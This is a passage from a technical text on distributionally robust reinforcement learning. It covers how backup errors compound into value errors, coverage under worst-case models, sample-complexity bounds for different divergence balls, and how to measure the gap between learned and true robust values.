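Let $T$ be the exact worst-case backup, with fixed point $Q^*$, and let $\hat T$ be an estimated backup, with fixed point $\hat Q$. Li and colleagues bound the distance between the two fixed points when both backups are contractions with factor $\gamma$. The difference splits into two parts:

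$$\hat Q-Q^*=\big(\hat T\hat Q-\hat TQ^*\big)+\big(\hat TQ^*-TQ^*\big).$$

The first part is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between $\hat Q$ and $Q^*$. The second is the error of a single backup, which we assume is at most $e$ at every state-action pair. Rearranging gives

$$\max_{s,a}|\hat Q-Q^*|\le\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The estimated backup has to be accurate only at $Q^*$, which does not depend on the sample. In fitted Q-iteration, each round has its own regression error, so $e$ must bound the error in every round.

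A small constant bias in the estimated next-state value can cause a much larger error in the learned values. If the estimate is too high by $b$ everywhere, the learned values rise by a constant $c$ that satisfies $c=\gamma(c+b)$, so $c=\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bias of 0.01 raises the learned values by 0.99.

In a task that never ends, a constant shift in the backup leaves the policy unchanged, but a bias that differs between actions can change it. Suppose an agent always returns to the same state and chooses between two actions, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.495. If the backup overrates the next state after the second action by 0.01, the agent picks that action every time. With $\gamma=0.99$, this policy is worth 49.5, which is 0.5 less than the best policy, but its estimated value is 50.49.

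Li and colleagues show that if the backup error is at most $e$ at every policy's robust value, the optimal policy for the estimated problem loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in robust value. Knowing only that the estimated $Q$ is within $e/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$ gives a weaker bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $e=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the two bounds are 2 and 200. The second is useless here because, with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100.

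The plug-in backup is a contraction because it is an exact worst-case backup around a different centre. A backup followed by a regression may not be a contraction. The backup shrinks the largest difference between two functions, while least squares controls the average squared difference, and the combination may shrink neither. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) addresses this by holding the targets fixed for a block of updates. It proves a finite-time bound on the distance to the optimal robust $Q$ for every discount factor below 1, using data from one trajectory.

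Total variation with a fail state has a smaller multiplier. The fail state adds a discount of $1-\rho$ per step, so each round multiplies errors by $\gamma(1-\rho)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.2$, the multiplier is $1/(1-0.792)\approx4.8$ instead of 100, and the bias of 0.01 grows only to about 0.05. In KL and Wasserstein backups, a constant shift in the next-state values shifts the worst-case expectation by the same amount, so the multiplier remains 100.

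### Average errors and the states that the worst model visits

Regression keeps the error small on average over the data, but the error at individual state-action pairs can still be large. Suppose the backup is wrong by 1 at one pair in 10,000 and exact elsewhere. The average error is 0.0001, but with $\gamma=0.99$ a policy that stays at the bad pair has a value error of 100. Under a coverage condition that no policy visits any pair more than 50 times as often as it occurs in the data, the value error is at most $50\times0.0001\times100=0.5$.

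The visits that matter are those under the worst-case model. Fix a policy $\pi$ with robust value $Q^\pi$, and let $P^*$ be the worst-case model for $Q^\pi$. Let $f$ be a learned estimate of $Q^\pi$, and let $\delta=f-T^\pi f$ be the amount by which $f$ exceeds its own exact backup under $\pi$. Since $P^*$ is one of the adversary's options against $f$ too, the worst case for $f$ is no higher than its expectation under $P^*$. Therefore

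$$f-Q^\pi\le\delta+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P^*,\pi}\big[f-Q^\pi\big].$$

Applying this inequality repeatedly along a trajectory gives

$$f(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a)\le\mathbb{E}_{P^*,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\delta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An overestimate is thus at most the discounted sum of the backup errors the agent encounters under $P^*$. Underestimates have a matching bound under the worst-case model for $f$. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses a similar sum for several agents and a finite number of steps, and calls the distribution of visits under the worst-case model the robust occupancy distribution.

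Data that cover the states the nominal model visits may miss states the worst-case model visits. In the earlier rare-event example, a KL adversary with $\rho=0.1$ raises the probability of a bad outcome from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. If reaching some region takes three such events in a row, the nominal model reaches it once in a million attempts and the worst-case model about once in 1,900. Errors in that region therefore count about 500 times as much in the robust value as in the regression loss.

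*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures this mismatch with the supremal visitation ratio, which compares how often a policy visits each state under the worst-case and nominal models. Its upper and lower regret bounds both involve this ratio. It also proves that with a fail state, transitions to any other state are less likely under the worst-case model than under the nominal one. This fits the earlier result that nominal coverage is enough for robust fitted Q-iteration.

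A Wasserstein adversary can move the agent to states that the nominal model never visits, where the ratio is infinite. Data that covers only the states the nominal model visits then does not bound the error. The learner needs data from a wider region, or a reason to believe that values change slowly enough to extrapolate from nearby states.

### Errors by sign

The sources of error push the backup in different directions:

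| Source of error | Effect on the estimated value |
|---|---|
| Too few next states per pair in the plug-in estimate | too high |
| Bad outcomes missing from the sample | too high |
| Dual function flexible enough to fit each record separately | too high |
| Badly fitted dual function, chosen without the next states in the targets | too low |
| Search over $y$ that misses the worst nearby state | too high |
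| Search over $y$ that finds a false dip in the value network | too low |
| Maximum over noisy estimates of next actions | too high |
| Using the lower of two value networks | too low |
| Regression error | either |
| Errors in a learned transition model | either |

The code of Panaganti and colleagues contains one of these corrections. It trains two value networks and weights the lower estimate by 0.75 and the higher one by 0.25. If the two estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, their weighted sum is 0.28 too low on average. Taking the maximum over next actions then raises the value by about 0.4 with only two equally good actions and independent errors, which more than cancels the correction.

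Two errors in a backup can cancel and leave the estimate correct. In Example A with a total-variation radius of 0.2, the worst-case value is 5.7. If the learner has never seen the fallen state and takes 2 as the lowest value, the estimate rises to 6.1. If the fitted threshold is also 9 instead of 10, the estimate falls by 0.4, back to 5.7.

The same two errors do not cancel for a safe action that always leads to a state worth 7.25. Its true worst case is 5.8, which makes it a better choice than Example A. But when the learner uses a lowest value of 2 and a threshold that is 1 too low, it estimates 5.4 for the safe action and prefers Example A. So a plausible value at one state-action pair, or a plausible average over many, does not show that the backup is accurate.

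### How many samples the theory requires

Finite problems with a simulator provide a reference point. For total variation, Shi and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithms, on the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal robust value:

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\min\Big\{\frac1{1-\gamma},\frac1\rho\Big\}.$$

The ordinary problem needs $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, so learning with a total-variation adversary is never harder, but learning with a chi-square ball can need far more samples. The next table omits the common factor $|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$, constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues' KL bound applies to the adversary with one budget per state.

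| Problem | Remaining factors | At $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ | $10^6$ |
| Total variation, $\rho=0.2$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-2}\rho^{-1}$ | $5\times10^4$ |
| Chi-square, $\rho=1$ | $(1+\rho)(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ | $2\times10^8$ |
| KL, $p_{\min}=0.1$ | $(1-\gamma)^{-4}p_{\min}^{-1}$ | $10^9$ |

The KL bound holds at every radius and stays finite as the radius shrinks. Li and colleagues note that with $n$ draws per pair, the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/\beta}$ for any $\beta\ge2$ if the smallest positive probability $p_{\min}$ has no lower limit.

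*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) studies the long-run average reward in finite problems. Because there is no discounting, its bounds contain the square of the span instead of a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The span is the gap between the best and worst starting states in total reward relative to the average.

None of these results covers continuous states, where some other structure must replace $|S|$ and $p_{\min}$. In *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) assume the learner knows how the next state depends on the state, action and noise, and must learn only the noise distribution. They derive the best possible rates for learning the robust value uniformly over all states, for a family of divergences that includes chi-square and for Wasserstein distance.

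Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, learn the dynamics too. They assume that

$$s'=f(s,a)+\omega,$$

where $\omega$ is Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The unknown function $f$ must be smooth in a precise sense: it belongs to the space of functions generated by a chosen kernel and has bounded norm there. States and actions must lie in a bounded, closed region, and the learner needs simulator access.

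Their method fits a Gaussian process, a regression model that gives both a prediction and a standard deviation at every state-action pair. The learner repeatedly queries the simulator at the pair with the largest standard deviation, then updates the model. After $N$ queries, the largest error in the predicted mean of the next state, over all pairs, is of order

$$\beta_N\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_{Nd}}{N}},$$

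where $d$ is the number of state dimensions, $\beta_N$ grows slowly, and $\Gamma_{Nd}$ measures how much $Nd$ observations can reveal about $f$. Because the bound is uniform, the learner doesn't need a coverage condition.

Their sample requirements for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal contain the common factor $\beta_N^2d^2\Gamma_{Nd}$ and the following terms:

| Ball | Dependence on $\varepsilon$ | Dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
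|---|---|---|
| KL | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | exponential |
| Chi-square | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | eighth power |
| Total variation | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | fourth power |

Ramesh and colleagues attribute the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to the fact that the dual form behind better chi-square rates applies only to finite problems. All three bounds also go to infinity as the radius shrinks to zero, as does the bound for robust fitted Q-iteration.

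For total variation, a direct argument avoids this. If the predicted mean is off by $\Delta$, the learned and true next-state distributions differ by at most about $0.4\Delta/\sigma$ in total variation. For any radius, the worst-case expectation changes by at most this distance times the range of the values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value error is at most about $0.4\Delta/(\sigma(1-\gamma)^2)$. This bound has the same powers of $\varepsilon$ and $1-\gamma$ as theirs, but lacks the factor $1/\rho^2$.

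The guarantee still requires a small model error. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a model error of 1 per cent of the noise's standard deviation, the direct bound is about 40, where values can be at most 100. With a fail state and $\rho=0.2$, the bound falls to about 0.09, where values can be at most 4.8. For a fixed model error, both bounds grow as the noise shrinks, because two narrow distributions with slightly different centres barely overlap.

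The theorems also assume that the learner can compute the optimal robust policy exactly for the learned model. In their experiments, Ramesh and colleagues use robust fitted Q-iteration for this step, on data generated by the learned model. This adds the errors of the dual function and the regression, which the theorems don't cover. The saving in simulator queries is nevertheless large:

| Task | State dimensions | Queries with the learned model | Queries for robust fitted Q-iteration alone |
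|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | about 1 million |
| CartPole | 4 | 150 | 225 million |
| Reacher | 8 | 2,000 | 2 million |

The two methods earned comparable rewards. The CartPole figure exaggerates the reduction in queries, because the planner that collected the data for the original method used 2,250 simulated steps to choose each action. The reduction also comes from the Gaussian process rather than from robustness, since ordinary fitted Q-iteration on the same learned model needed the same number of queries, though it generally earned less reward as the changes to the simulator grew.

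### What perturbation sweeps measure

Ramesh and colleagues tested their policies with perturbation sweeps, changing one physical parameter step by step and recording the reward. They changed the force on the CartPole by up to 300 per cent, gravity by up to 100 per cent in either direction, the pendulum's length, and the stiffness of Reacher's joints. Panaganti and colleagues used similar sweeps.

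A parameter sweep measures reward in particular environments, which may lie outside the uncertainty set. In a deterministic simulator, changing a length or stiffness moves the next state to a different point. The total-variation distance from the nominal model is then 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, so the altered environment lies outside every total-variation ball with $\rho<1$ and every KL ball of finite radius. A good reward there is useful to know about, but the robust value does not guarantee it.

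If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the parameter shifts the mean next state by $\Delta$, the KL divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a KL ball of radius 0.5 covers shifts up to $\sigma$. A total-variation ball of radius 0.2 covers shifts up to about $0.5\sigma$. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ covers shifts up to $\rho$, regardless of the noise.

If a random action replaces the agent's choice with probability 0.4, the next-state distribution moves by at most 0.4 in total variation. The CartPole test of Panaganti and colleagues at this noise level therefore lies inside their ball of radius 0.5. A policy's robust value cannot exceed its expected discounted return in any environment inside the ball, so a learned value higher than the return in one of them must be an overestimate. A lower learned value may still be too high, because the policy could do much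 worse under another model in the ball.

Choosing the radius from such sweeps favours the robust method. If five radii, the number Panaganti and colleagues tried, are equally good and each measured average has a standard error of 100 points, the best of the five will look about 116 points better than it is. Choosing the radius on one set of altered environments and reporting results on another would remove this advantage, but would still not show whether the learned value matches the robust value for that radius.

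### Measuring the gap itself

To measure the gap, one needs a problem whose robust value is known. A simple continuous case has an exact solution. Let the state be a number $s$, let the reward equal $s$, and let the next state be $0.9s$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. There is only one action. The robust value for a KL ball is a straight line:

$$V(s)=ks-\frac{\gamma k\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}}{1-\gamma},\qquad k=\frac{1}{1-0.9\gamma}.$$

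With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.02$, the robust value at $s=0$ is about $-18.2$, while the ordinary value is 0. A learner that puts one next state inside the logarithm would report 0. A learner that uses the best $\lambda$ and ten generated next states per pair misses about 5 per cent of the reduction in each backup. Each error is less than 0.01, but these errors add up to make the final value about 0.9 too high. For a Wasserstein ball, the constant is $-\gamma k\rho/(1-\gamma)$.

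This test is too easy for a dual function, because the best $\lambda$ is the same at every state. A harder test would have one or two state dimensions, several actions, noise that varies with the state, and a cliff like the one in Example D. The experimenter knows the nominal model, so the test has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into a fine grid, solve the dual problem exactly at every grid point and action, and repeat the backup until the values settle.
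2. Halve the grid spacing and repeat until the answer stops changing. The backup also multiplies the grid's own error by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.
3. Train the learner on samples and compare its $Q$ with the grid solution at every point, keeping the sign of the difference.
4. Fix the learned policy and compute its robust value on the same grid. The shortfall from the optimal robust value is the loss that matters.

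With 1,000 grid points, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.99$, reducing the initial error by a factor of 10,000 takes about 920 rounds, which means solving about 9 million one-variable problems. An ordinary computer can handle this, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The same set-up can separate errors that cancel. The experimenter can replace the fitted dual function with the exact one, then the generated next states with real ones, and record how the value changes after each replacement.

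Li and colleagues compare the robust value computed from the true demand distribution with the value computed from samples in a finite problem. Their shop has 16 stock levels, including backlogs, and 6 possible orders, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=1/6$. For both KL and chi-square balls, the gap shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of draws per state-action pair, as their theorem predicts. In a second problem with up to 1,000 states and a fixed number of draws per pair, the error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs.

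The sweeps of Ramesh and colleagues and Panaganti and colleagues compare rewards between agents, so they cannot show how far either agent's value lies from the robust value. Lu, Sester and Zhang's share-trading test, which has a continuous setting, comes closer to showing this, but it measures the bias of single backups, not of the fixed point.
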